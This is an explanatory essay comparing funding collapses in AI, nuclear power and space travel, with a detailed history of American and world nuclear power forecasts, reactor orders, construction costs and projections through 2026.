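# Reversals of expectation in AI, nuclear power and space travel, and their bearing on AI forecasts

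## What counts as a reversal of expectations, and which technologies have had one

In the 1950s and 1960s, governments, companies and many engineers expected nuclear power, human space travel and artificial intelligence (AI) to change ordinary life within a few decades. Each field then lost much of its funding or many of its customers well before the expected changes arrived. People who doubt today's AI forecasts often cite these cases, and the strength of the comparison depends on what went wrong in each.

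A fission reactor produces heat by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, usually uranium. Each split releases neutrons, which split further nuclei, and operators keep this chain reaction steady with materials that absorb neutrons. In a power station, the heat makes steam that turns a turbine, as in a coal plant. Electricity companies, especially in the United States, ordered large numbers of reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s and then cancelled many of them.

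A launch vehicle is a rocket that carries people or cargo into space. It carries its own oxygen as well as its fuel. Orbiting near the Earth requires a speed of nearly eight kilometres per second, which is easier to reach with less weight, so the rocket drops empty tanks and engines on the way up. Only a few per cent of the mass that leaves the ground reaches orbit as payload, which is one reason space travel costs so much. American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, after Congress had begun to cut the space agency's budget.

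Most early AI was symbolic, meaning that people wrote down the rules and the program applied them. Such a program stores facts as symbols, such as "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal", and derives new facts from them or searches for steps that lead to a goal. Most current AI systems instead adjust very large sets of numbers until their output fits the data. Symbolic programs proved theorems and played board games in the 1950s and 1960s, and some of their makers concluded that general intelligence was near. Public funders in the United States and Britain cut their support in the 1970s, and a commercial boom in rule-based systems ended in the late 1980s.

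A technology has had a reversal of expectations if the people who paid for it expected results by particular dates, and orders, budgets or funding then fell by at least half within about a decade. The dates matter because nobody can show that an undated hope has failed. Counting only the expectations of those who paid excludes novels and magazine covers, whose makers lost nothing when the technology arrived late. A company that orders a reactor stakes money on what it expects, and its later orders show how those expectations changed.

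The threshold of one half is a choice. A threshold of one fifth would include falls caused by ordinary recessions and changes of government, and one of nine tenths would leave little besides bankruptcies. A 2023 forum post on the prospect of another AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest in AI research after high hopes, also used one half. It defined a winter as a drop of 50% or more in annual global investment in AI, and gave this a 5% chance of happening by 2030. That definition doesn't require dated expectations, and it covers investment worldwide, which is less likely to halve than one country's orders or one agency's budget. *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025) gives Stanford University's count of corporate investment in AI worldwide as $252.3 billion for 2024. Measured from that year, a winter would mean annual investment of about $126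 billion or less.

The choice of starting year can matter as much as the threshold. A customer who buys ten units one year, thirty the next and ten the year after has cut orders by two thirds from the peak, even if its expectations never changed, so an average over several years is a safer baseline than a single peak year. Budgets also need to be adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices in the United States roughly doubled between 1970 and 1980, so an agency whose budget stayed the same in dollars lost about half of its buying power.

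### Capability, cost and deployment

People often confuse three kinds of technology forecast. A capability forecast is a claim that something will be technically possible by a given date. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made one in 1965 when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A cost forecast is a claim about what a technology will cost by a given date. In the most famous example, though a loosely dated one, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". A deployment forecast is a claim about how widely people will build or use a technology. For example, some futurologists in the 1990s thought that everyone would do all their shopping online within a couple of years, according to *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (*The Economist*,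 2024).

Any of these can fail while the others succeed. Online shopping was technically possible in the mid-1990s, and many households could afford it by 2000, but most people still bought most things in shops. The drop in spending that marks a reversal therefore does not show which forecast was wrong. Spending may fall because the device does not work, because it works but costs more than anyone will pay, or because fewer people want it than expected. Anyone who uses past reversals to cast doubt on a forecast of AI capabilities needs cases in which the capability forecast was wrong.

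Cost and deployment are harder to separate than this suggests, because for many technologies the price depends on how much the makers have already built. The learning curve is the relation between a technology's unit cost and the total amount produced so far. Its usual form is

C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, x is the total number of units built so far, C(x) is the cost of the latest one, and b measures how fast the cost falls. Going from x to 2x units multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever x is. The learning rate is the share of the cost that each doubling removes, which is 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32, so the cost falls by a fifth with each doubling of output. If the first unit costs $100 million, the second costs $80 million, the fourth $64 million, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $11 million. Theodore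 Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published the relation in 1936 from the records of aircraft factories, where the labour needed for each aeroplane fell at about this rate.

In the formula, cost depends on the number of units built, not on the date. A forecaster who predicts a price for a certain year is therefore also predicting, usually without saying so, that customers will have bought a certain number of units by then. Suppose that a maker has built 100 units and expects to reach 1,600 in ten years. That is four doublings, and at a learning rate of 20% the cost falls by 59%. If customers stop buying when the total reaches 200, there is only one doubling and the cost falls by 20%. The cost forecast is then wrong because the deployment forecast was wrong, and the higher price puts off more customers. The learning curve is a regularity in past data, with a different b for each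 technology, and b can be negative. Costs can rise with experience when each new unit has to meet stricter rules than the last, as happened with reactors in some countries.

### Railways, telecoms, Concorde, fusion and gene therapy

British investors of the mid-1840s, including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill, according to *The Economist*, bought railway shares expecting good dividends soon after the lines opened. Share prices began to fall late in 1845. Construction spending peaked about two years later and had dropped by well over half by the early 1850s, so the case meets both conditions for a reversal. The companies still built much of the national network with the capital they had raised, and passenger numbers kept rising through the slump. But shareholders earned less than they had hoped, partly because rival companies had built lines for the same traffic, and none of the three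 kinds of forecast quite covers that failure.

The collapse in telecoms and internet shares that began in 2000 followed a similar pattern and is better documented. During the boom, network companies laid more than 80 million miles of optical fibre across the United States. Smith writes that they did so partly because WorldCom, a large carrier, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the claimed rate would multiply traffic by about 2,000, and the true rate by about eight. Four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused. Revenue at Ciena, which sold equipment for these networks, fell 81%, from $1.6 billion to $300 million.

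Those percentages may be unreliable, because Fortune used generative AI to write the first draft of Smith's article, although an editor then checked it. The share of unused fibre also makes the mistake look larger than it was. Companies lay spare strands on purpose because digging the trench is most of the expense, and equipment of the kind Ciena sold let each strand carry far more data than before. Even so, investment collapsed while internet use kept growing fast. Anyone who concluded from the fall in investment in 2002 that the internet had failed would have been wrong, though their pessimism about telecoms shares would have been justified.

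Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France agreed to build in 1962, performed as its engineers had promised, but the forecast of its deployment was too high by a factor of about five. It first flew in 1969, entered service in 1976 and carried about 100 passengers across the Atlantic in some three and a half hours, at twice the speed of sound. Airlines had once held options on more than 70 of the aircraft. Pan Am and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973 and most of the others followed, because Concorde burned a great deal of fuel per passenger and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land that same year. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, flew it, with 14 aircraft in total. The small market also kept the aircraft expensive. The factories built only 20, including prototypes. If the unit cost had fallen by 20% with each doubling of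 total production, the 200th would have cost a little less than half as much as the 20th.

Fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, is a boundary case. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. They did not, and later target dates slipped too. The governments that signed the 2006 agreement to build ITER, a large experimental reactor in France, planned to start it up in 2016. In 2024 its managers put the start of research at 2034. Fusion has supplied no commercial electricity so far, yet worldwide funding never collapsed all at once. The American budget came closest, falling by about half between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, but the European and Japanese programmes carried on.

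Fusion has a long record of missed forecasts but no clear reversal, which makes it awkward to leave out. A list of only the technologies whose funding collapsed omits forecasts that failed without a collapse, as well as those that came true. Studies that did not select their forecasts by outcome are therefore a separate and better source on accuracy.

Gene therapy fits the popular picture of a reversal better than the definition. Doctors treat a disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, usually with a modified virus as the carrier. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old American, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and a few years later several children in a French trial for an inherited immune deficiency developed leukaemia. Regulators halted trials and some companies left the field. Discover's *Science, Journalism, and the Hype Cycle* describes wild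 expectations in the 1990s, a crash and a return. The field did recover, and European regulators approved a first gene therapy in 2012, while American regulators approved one for an inherited form of blindness in 2017. But it is hard to establish whether total funding ever fell by half, because the money came from so many public and private sources. Not everyone shared the original hopes, either. *Expectations and beliefs in science communication*, which compares British, Danish and German writing on gene therapy from the early 1990s, found that over-optimism was much stronger in some places than in others.

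### The hype cycle as a general law

The best-known candidate for a single pattern behind all these cases is the hype cycle, a chart that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. Publicity about a breakthrough raises expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations", and disappointment then lowers them into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover slowly along a "slope of enlightenment" as users work out what the technology is good for, and level off at a "plateau of productivity" when it comes into wide use. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) compare this with the older S-curve, which plots how many people have adopted a technology over time. Most of the rise and fall in Gartner's chart happens before many people have adopted the technology.

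Shi and Herniman also note that the vertical axis of the chart is ambiguous, since users of the model have taken it to mean both expectations and visibility, neither of which measures spending. In August 2024 Gartner (2024) placed generative AI, which produces text and images, past its peak of inflated expectations. A year later, by Smith's account, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had pledged a record $320 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it for AI. A technology can evidently pass Gartner's peak while its funders are still increasing their spending, and in that case it has had no reversal.

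The pattern does exist in some fields. According to Shi and Herniman, Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand public statements of expectation about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, and found signs of a hype cycle in all three biofuel technologies they followed. But it is a mistake to treat the chart as a law that holds for technologies in general.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, reviewed Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They tested three of these (tidal power, solar cells and a way of turning coal into gas before burning it) against counts of news articles and internet searches. Based on the results, they strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended that Gartner adopt a mathematical model that would use data to place each technology on the curve. Dedehayir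 and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and reported inconsistencies. They still suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within the existing models of a technology's life, without assuming that every technology goes through all three.

*Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that patterns of hype vary a lot. How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels, from individual projects to the whole field, fitted together. A field can presumably survive a failed project if its backers still believe in the field's wider promise.

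Studies of three technologies at a time can show that the cycle isn't universal, but not how often it holds. The closest thing to an estimate comes from *The Economist*, which extended investor Michael Mullany's 2016 analysis of many years of Gartner's charts. Perhaps a fifth of the technologies went from excitement through a trough of despondency to wide use. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten never came out. If coming out means reaching wide use, these two estimates imply that about half of the technologies entered the trough (a fifth divided by four tenths). Cloud computing and social media spread widely without a bust, and solar power seems to have done the same. Carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers attracted excitement but never recovered after it faded.

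These numbers are rough, because Gartner's analysts decide which technologies to plot, where to put them and when to stop plotting them, and a technology that drops off the chart has not necessarily failed. Still, on these estimates a technology has about an even chance of entering the trough and less than an even chance of leaving it. That undermines two common uses of the hype cycle, by technology enthusiasts to argue that success would follow a slump in AI, and by sceptics to argue that a slump must come. An analysis of Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016, quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, also found that the median technology does not follow the cycle. It attributed the contrary impression to biases in how people remember the emergence of technologies, which may explain why the chart still persuades people.

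### Why promoters promise much

High expectations that later sink are common enough to need an explanation, even if there is no general law. One explanation comes from the sociology of expectations, which studies how shared beliefs about a future technology affect the work people do on it. On this view, a promise is partly a prediction and partly a way to get things done. Promoters of a new technology have to raise money before they have a product to show. Alkemade and Suurs argue, in Shi and Herniman's summary, that expected performance influences decisions more than actual performance at this stage, because hardly any measurements exist. Without measurements, funders struggle to tell realistic proposals from inflated ones, and promoters risk losing grants to rivals who promise more.

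Promises also help researchers, suppliers and investors coordinate. Shi and Herniman cite work by the sociologist Kornelia Konrad, who found that collective expectations give these groups a common point of reference, so that each can commit resources on the assumption that the others will. Funders later turn the promise into requirements, with milestones and dates, and judge the field against them. The sociologist Harro van Lente called this a promise-requirement cycle. A promoter who secured money by promising results in ten years may therefore lose funding if the results have not arrived by then.

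This can produce forecasts that are too early even when everyone is honest. Suppose that a machine will really take 20 years to build, and that ten teams make honest estimates that scatter around 20 years with a standard deviation of five. If the funder picks the team with the shortest estimate, that estimate will on average be a little over 12 years. The public then hears that forecast more than the other nine. The bias grows with the number of competing teams and with their uncertainty, and both tend to be large when a technology is new and fashionable.

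Promoters are not always wrong, and they do not always deny the hype. Smith quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Both can be true, since the railways and the internet were each the object of a mania and still changed the economy. A widely shared expectation can even help to make itself true. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later revised to every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers came to treat the trend as a schedule and invested to keep to it. Conversely, once those paying for a technology lose confidence, suppliers close their production lines and researchers move to other work, and progress slows for reasons that may have little to do with what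 the technology could have done.

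## Nuclear power

Lewis Strauss predicted electricity "too cheap to meter" in a speech to science writers in September 1954. In the same passage he predicted safe high-speed travel, an end to great regional famines and much longer lives. He said "our children" would enjoy the electricity, but gave no year. He also said he was speaking as a private person, because a serious government body should not make predictions.

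Some defenders of the nuclear industry say that Strauss meant fusion, not fission. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, argued in 1980 that Strauss championed the fusion programme of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) but could not name it because it was still secret. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), disputes this in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, and the evidence points to fission. Strauss's papers contain no sign that he meant fusion, and his staff's suggestions for the speech were about reactors and other current AEC business. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction and said the day might be close at hand. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

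Either way, the speech is weak evidence of what the people who paid for reactors expected. *Electrical World*, a trade magazine, called the phrase a delusion. The president of Cleveland's electricity company called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff. Strauss himself opposed a large government reactor-building programme in 1956, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*. The AEC's forecasts of reactor capacity are better evidence, since they included dates and numbers, and utilities ordered reactors on similar expectations.

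### The official forecasts

The capacity of a power station is the most it can produce at one time. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large reactor. Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, collected twelve years of forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980:

| Year of forecast | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1967 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1974 |
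|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected US capacity in 1980 (GW) | 40 | 75 | 95 | 145 | 150 | 151 | 132 | 102 |

The United States had about 52 GW of nuclear capacity in 1980. The 1962 forecast was too low, while the 1970 forecast was almost three times the actual figure, although forecasters by then had eight more years of experience and a shorter period to predict. Even the 1974 forecast, made only six years ahead, was about twice the actual figure. The errors grew because forecasters based their forecasts on reactor orders. During the boom of 1967, Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, observed that the top of each AEC forecast range tended to become the bottom of the next.

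Forecasts for the end of the century missed by much more. In 1972 the AEC forecast that the United States would have 825 to 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article for the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA). The country had about 98 GW that year. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes a forecast of 1,200 GW to the EIA. Congress created the EIA only in 1977, so the figure may well come from the AEC, whose range includes it.

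The *Bulletin* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear energy, published similar outlooks. *Atomic Energy in the United States in 1992*, written in 1972 by AEC commissioner Larson, predicted that American electricity demand would at least triple in twenty years and that nuclear power would supply about half of it. By 1992, demand had grown by about three quarters and nuclear power supplied about a fifth of it. Larson had warned that he was not strongly confident in two of his assumptions: that demand would keep growing as before and that no major new energy source would appear.

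In 1975, Goodman and Krymm forecast the world's nuclear capacity in 2000. Their main estimate was 3,600 GW, and their maximum, which assumed that utilities chose what to build on cost alone, was 5,300 GW. In 1980, Krymm and Charpentier lowered the forecast to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW in *Nuclear Power Development*. The actual figure was about 350 GW. The main 1975 estimate was about ten times that, and the low end of the 1980 range, which they called relatively modest, was almost three times that.

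### Fixed prices, a flood of orders and the collapse

American utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers after manufacturers offered them at fixed prices. Under a "turnkey" contract, General Electric or Westinghouse built a complete power station for an agreed price and paid for any cost overruns. Both companies expected to make up early losses through later sales. In 1966, General Electric announced that it would stop offering turnkey contracts because site preparation and construction costs had risen sharply and it expected to lose money on its remaining orders. From then on, the utilities carried most of the risk.

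Quoted prices fell to their lowest point that year. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal utility, compared a nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama with a coal plant and found construction costs almost equal, at $116 and $117 per kilowatt. Including fuel, it expected nuclear electricity to be 17% cheaper. A year later the Authority raised its estimate of the cost of nuclear power by 15% and called the comparison "about a standoff", Resources reported. These estimates had little operating experience behind them. The 16 American plants able to operate in October 1967 had an average capacity of about 175 megawatts, while the newest plans called for units of about 900 megawatts, five times as large.

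American utilities nevertheless ordered an average of 23 reactors a year from 1965 to 1973. By the end of September 1974, they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to an official industry report quoted in Davis (2019), *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They announced only 13 new units in the next four years, an average of just over three a year. They placed the last order of that period in 1978, and no American reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978 ever went into service. Utilities eventually cancelled 138 units, compared with 103 in operation, according to Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, a critical French report.

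Reactor orders also fell internationally, though less steeply. In Krymm and Charpentier's table, orders average 48 reactors a year for 1972 to 1974 and 14 a year for 1976 to 1978, a drop of about 70%. This meets the definition of a reversal even when three-year averages are used instead of the single peak year.

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water leaked out. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. Very little radioactive material escaped from the plant. New orders for American reactors had nearly stopped four years earlier, although popular accounts often date the end of the country's nuclear boom to the accident. That April, a paper for the Executive Seminar in National and International Affairs (1979), a course for senior American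 officials, predicted that existing supporters of nuclear power would stay loyal and that neutral people would start to doubt whether the risks were worth it.

The accident did hurt the plants that already existed or were under construction. The NRC tightened its rules and shut several reactors until their owners could show compliance. The regulatory changes and shutdowns, along with corrosion in older plants and poor management at some companies, kept American reactors out of service more than 30% of the time every year from 1979 to 1989.

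### Why the orders stopped

The official report of 1974 blamed an unexpected drop in electricity demand and unexpected inflation that made it hard for utilities to raise money. The timing supports this explanation. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, but it stopped growing in 1974 and then grew at less than half the old rate.

A reactor took about eight years from contract to operation, so utilities had to order for the demand they expected by then. Demand growing at 7% a year rises by 72% in that time. If growth turns out to be 2.5%, demand rises by only 22%, and more than two thirds of the planned expansion is unnecessary. Utilities also cancelled coal-fired plants, 63 units between 1975 and the mid-1980s, compared with more than 100 nuclear units. They cancelled more nuclear projects because nuclear plants cost more and took longer to build.

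Slower growth in demand also explains much of the forecasting error. If the AEC assumed in 1972 that electricity use would keep growing at 7% a year, as forecasters then usually did, it expected use to multiply by 6.6 by 2000. Use actually multiplied by about 2.2. On that assumption, the demand forecast was three times the actual figure, which accounts for all but a factor of about 2.8 of the total error of 8.4 at the low end. At the low end of their 1980 world forecast, Krymm and Charpentier likewise overestimated both electricity production in 2000, by a factor of about 1.4, and the nuclear share, by a factor of about 1.6. Forecasters also overestimated energy use across all fuels. They put world energy use in 2000 at 520 to 630 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), when it turned out to be 414, according to the IAEA.

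Electricity demand also fell short of forecasts in France. In 1973 a government commission forecast that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2000, but it used about 430. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned utility, still abandoned none of its reactor orders. By 1985 it had built or ordered 54 of the 58 reactors that made up its fleet, and the IAEA's *Energy, Electricity And Nuclear Power* (2007) put the nuclear share of French electricity at 78%. Slower demand therefore does not stop a nuclear programme by itself, but it does when the reactors' buyers bear the loss and can cancel their orders. The state backed EDF's borrowing, and the government was determined to replace imported oil. In Global Chance's view, EDF ended up with too many power stations.

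Interest rates worked in the same direction as demand. The rate that American banks charged their best corporate customers rose from about 5% in early 1972 to 12% in mid-1974, and passed 20% in 1980. A reactor earns nothing until it is finished, so interest on the money already spent piles up. If a builder spends evenly over T years at an interest rate r, the total cost is the construction cost multiplied by

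(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

A plant with construction costs of $1 billion comes to $1.17 billion with interest if it takes six years to build at a rate of 5%, and $2.24 billion if it takes twelve years at 12%. High rates and long delays make each other worse, so a regulator or court that holds up a half-finished plant adds far more to its cost when rates are high.

Krymm and Charpentier argued that the causes had to be human and political rather than economic, because nuclear plants were still cheaper than oil-fired ones and, in most industrial countries, cheaper than coal-fired ones. But a cost comparison only shows which kind of plant a utility should build if it needs one. Many utilities no longer needed a new plant, and some could no longer borrow enough to build a nuclear one, which had the highest initial cost.

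Public opposition grew at the right time to help explain why nuclear power fell short of expectations. WISE, an anti-nuclear organisation, dates the first dissent in Europe to the late 1960s and mass movements to the mid-1970s. Opposition was clearly decisive in Austria, where voters refused in 1978 to let a finished reactor start. The American evidence is weaker, since all seven states that voted in 1976 on proposals to restrict nuclear power rejected them. American opponents had more influence over individual projects. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, which cost about $6 billion, never entered commercial service because local authorities would not take part in an evacuation plan.

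Safety rules raised costs, but they cannot explain why costs differed so much between plants under the same rules. Construction of the second reactor at St Lucie in Florida lasted from 1977 to 1983, despite the Three Mile Island accident, while other reactors took twice as long. Dozens of American utilities managed their own projects, often with a different design and contractor each time. The official 1974 report listed late equipment, scarce skilled workers and falling productivity on site alongside regulation, and noted that large coal plants shared many of these problems.

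South Korea fits nearly every explanation, so it is less helpful for choosing between them. Demand there grew fast for decades, a state-owned utility built the reactors, the government financed heavy industry on favourable terms, and an authoritarian regime tolerated little opposition until the late 1980s. By 2007 nuclear power supplied 39% of the country's electricity. The Korean case is mainly useful as evidence against the claim that reactors must become more expensive wherever people build them.

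### What the cost studies found

A 2008 report by the US Congressional Budget Office compared the estimated and actual construction costs, excluding interest ("overnight" costs), of 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. On average, the reactors cost about three times their owners' initial estimates. Even those begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice the estimates, and most of them were running before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

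*A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants* (Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman, 2007) estimated the full cost of electricity from each of 99 American reactors, using construction, interest, fuel and operating costs and actual output over the reactor's life. After adjustment for inflation, the later reactors cost several times as much to build as the early ones, and costs varied very widely between plants. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1970 therefore faced both a high cost and great uncertainty about how high it would be.

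In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Arnulf Grubler (2010) used France to test the obvious explanation, that American utilities had organised the work badly. France had one customer, one main supplier, standard designs and stable regulation. Grubler estimated the cost of each reactor from EDF's yearly investment figures, because EDF had not published costs by reactor. He concluded that the last reactors cost more than three times as much per kilowatt as the first, after adjusting for inflation, and called this negative learning.

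Two years later the French national audit office published EDF's own figures, which show a much smaller rise. In 2010 money, the first large plant cost about €1,070 per kilowatt, and the two newest cost about €2,060 and €1,370. Total French capacity doubled about five times between the first plant and the last, so cost rose by roughly 10% with each doubling, based on the average of the two newest plants. On a typical learning curve, it would have fallen. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque analysed the audit figures and found that costs rose as EDF moved to larger designs and fell when it repeated the same one. Good organisation seems to have slowed the rise in France without preventing it.

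In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. They worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power. Costs rose steeply in the United States after the late 1960s and more gently in most other countries. In South Korea, costs fell by roughly half between the first imported reactor and the latest domestic ones. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

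Two replies followed in the same journal. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that overnight costs exclude the interest that builds up during delays, which was one of the main problems, and that nobody had independently checked the Korean figures. They also criticised the use of early demonstration and turnkey plants as a starting point, because a turnkey price reflected what the manufacturer chose to charge. Alexander Gilbert, Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that the study ignored overruns against budget. Lovering and her colleagues answered that overnight costs are the right measure for separating changes in construction from changes in interest rates. Overnight costs are needed to judge whether builders learned, but a utility deciding whether to order a plant needs the total cost. The doubt about the Korean data is more serious, because the case for falling costs rests heavily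 on one company's figures.

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction call for a new approach to engineering design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke the costs of American nuclear plants into components and traced how quantities, prices and labour changed over five decades. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the increase in costs came from "soft" factors such as engineering and on-site supervision, not from the reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that. In recent projects, workers installed material at as little as a thirteenth of the rate the industry expected.

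The effects of regulation and site management are hard to separate in these numbers, because a rule introduced during construction creates extra supervision, rework and idle labour. But the studies' shared findings are enough to explain why the early forecasts failed. Forecasters assumed that reactors would get cheaper with repetition, but American builders rarely repeated a design under stable conditions.

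### Forecasts made after the collapse

After reactor orders dried up, official forecasts became too low instead of too high. Nuclear Engineering International (2005) reported that the EIA's projections of world nuclear capacity in 2000 were too low even in the 1999 edition. The forecasters assumed that old reactors would close when their licences expired and that almost nobody would build new ones. In about 1999, edie's *nuclear power no longer competitive* said capacity would soon "almost certainly decline precipitously". Instead, it rose from about 350 GW in 2000 to 393 GW in 2020, because Asian countries built reactors and many American owners obtained 20-year licence extensions. Each reactor also produced more electricity. Output averaged 67% of the theoretical maximum in 1990 and more than 80% from the early 2000s, according to the IAEA.

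The EIA then raised its forecast for 2020 every year, from about 303 GW in the 2000 edition to 411 GW in the 2005 edition. The first was 23% too low and the last 5% too high. These errors are much smaller than those of the 1970s, mainly because most of the reactors that would be running in 2020 already existed. It is much easier to forecast how long existing plants will last than how many new ones people will order.

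By then, people in the industry were talking about a nuclear renaissance. Oil and gas prices were rising, governments wanted to cut carbon emissions, and in 2005 Congress offered loan guarantees and tax credits for new reactors. American companies applied for licences to build 28. *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007) reported an IAEA projection of 447 to 679 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2030, and a year later the IAEA raised the range to 473 to 748 GW. The low projection of 2007 counted only reactors under construction or firmly planned. Capacity was 377 GW at the end of 2025, so the world would have to add a net 70 GW in five years to reach even the low projection.

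The nuclear renaissance was already in trouble before the Fukushima accident. The recession of 2008 cut electricity demand, and new drilling methods made natural gas cheap in the United States, so most of the American applicants slowed down or withdrew. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Without power for the cooling pumps, three reactor cores melted. The accident affected existing plants far more than Three Mile Island had. Japan shut down all of its more than 50 reactors within 14 months and had restarted only 14 by the end of 2025. Germany closed eight reactors almost at once and the last three in 2023.

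Utilities finished two of the 28 American reactors. Georgia Power and its partners expected the third and fourth units at Vogtle to cost about $14 billion and to start in 2016 and 2017. The units entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, including financing. In South Carolina, the owners of the V. C. Summer plant had spent about $9 billion on two reactors of the same design when they abandoned them in July 2017, four months after Westinghouse, the designer, filed for bankruptcy. Builders had started both projects before the detailed design was complete, and few American suppliers or workers had recent experience of nuclear construction.

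Official forecasters had been more realistic about new reactors than the manufacturer, Westinghouse. In 2005 the US Energy Information Administration's main projection contained no new American reactors before 2025. It added 25 GW only in an alternative case that assumed cost reductions in line with Westinghouse's estimates. The actual addition was 2.2 GW. France had been the model of good organisation, but it had similar trouble. EDF began building a reactor at Flamanville in 2007, planned to finish it in 2012, and connected it to the grid in December 2024 at about four times the original budget. Before Flamanville, France had gone well over a decade without starting construction of a reactor, which suggests that a country can lose the ability to build them.

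### The position in late 2026

At the end of 2025 the world had 413 operable reactors with a capacity of 377.1 GW, according to IAEA figures in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026). They produced roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours that year, 1% more than in 2024. Total electricity production grew faster, so the nuclear share fell from 8.7% to 8.4%, about half its peak in the 1990s. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, gave the share as 10% in a speech in October 2026, which his agency's statistics do not support. He also said that more than 60 reactors were under construction, according to KSL's *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*. Nearly half of them are in China.

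American companies are also trying to reopen closed plants. Holtec won permission in 2025 to return the Palisades reactor in Michigan to operating status. Constellation plans to restart the undamaged first reactor at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, after Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy its output for 20 years. Google signed a similar agreement in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The three plants have a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW, or 0.6% of world nuclear capacity.

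Among the other contracts for data centres, Meta's 2025 agreement to buy the output of the Clinton reactor in Illinois helped to keep an existing plant open but added almost no capacity. Google's agreement with Kairos Power, for 500 megawatts by 2035, and Amazon's plan with X-energy, for more than 5 GW by 2039, concern new designs that have never supplied a commercial customer. Like the orders of the early 1970s, both are statements of intent with dates far enough away to slip. However, technology companies can pay more for electricity than most customers.

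In September 2026 the IAEA raised its projections for the sixth year in a row. It now expects between 641 and 1,045 GW by 2050 and between 696 and 1,284 GW by 2060. The high figure for 2050 is close to Krymm and Charpentier's low figure for 2000, published in 1980. In 2020 the IAEA's range for 2050 was 363 to 715 GW (World Nuclear News, *IAEA forecasts doubling of nuclear capacity by 2050 in 'high case'*). The low end has since risen by more than three quarters, while actual capacity has fallen slightly from 393 GW, partly because the IAEA no longer counts idle Japanese reactors as operating. The revisions therefore reflect changes in policy and plans rather than in construction.

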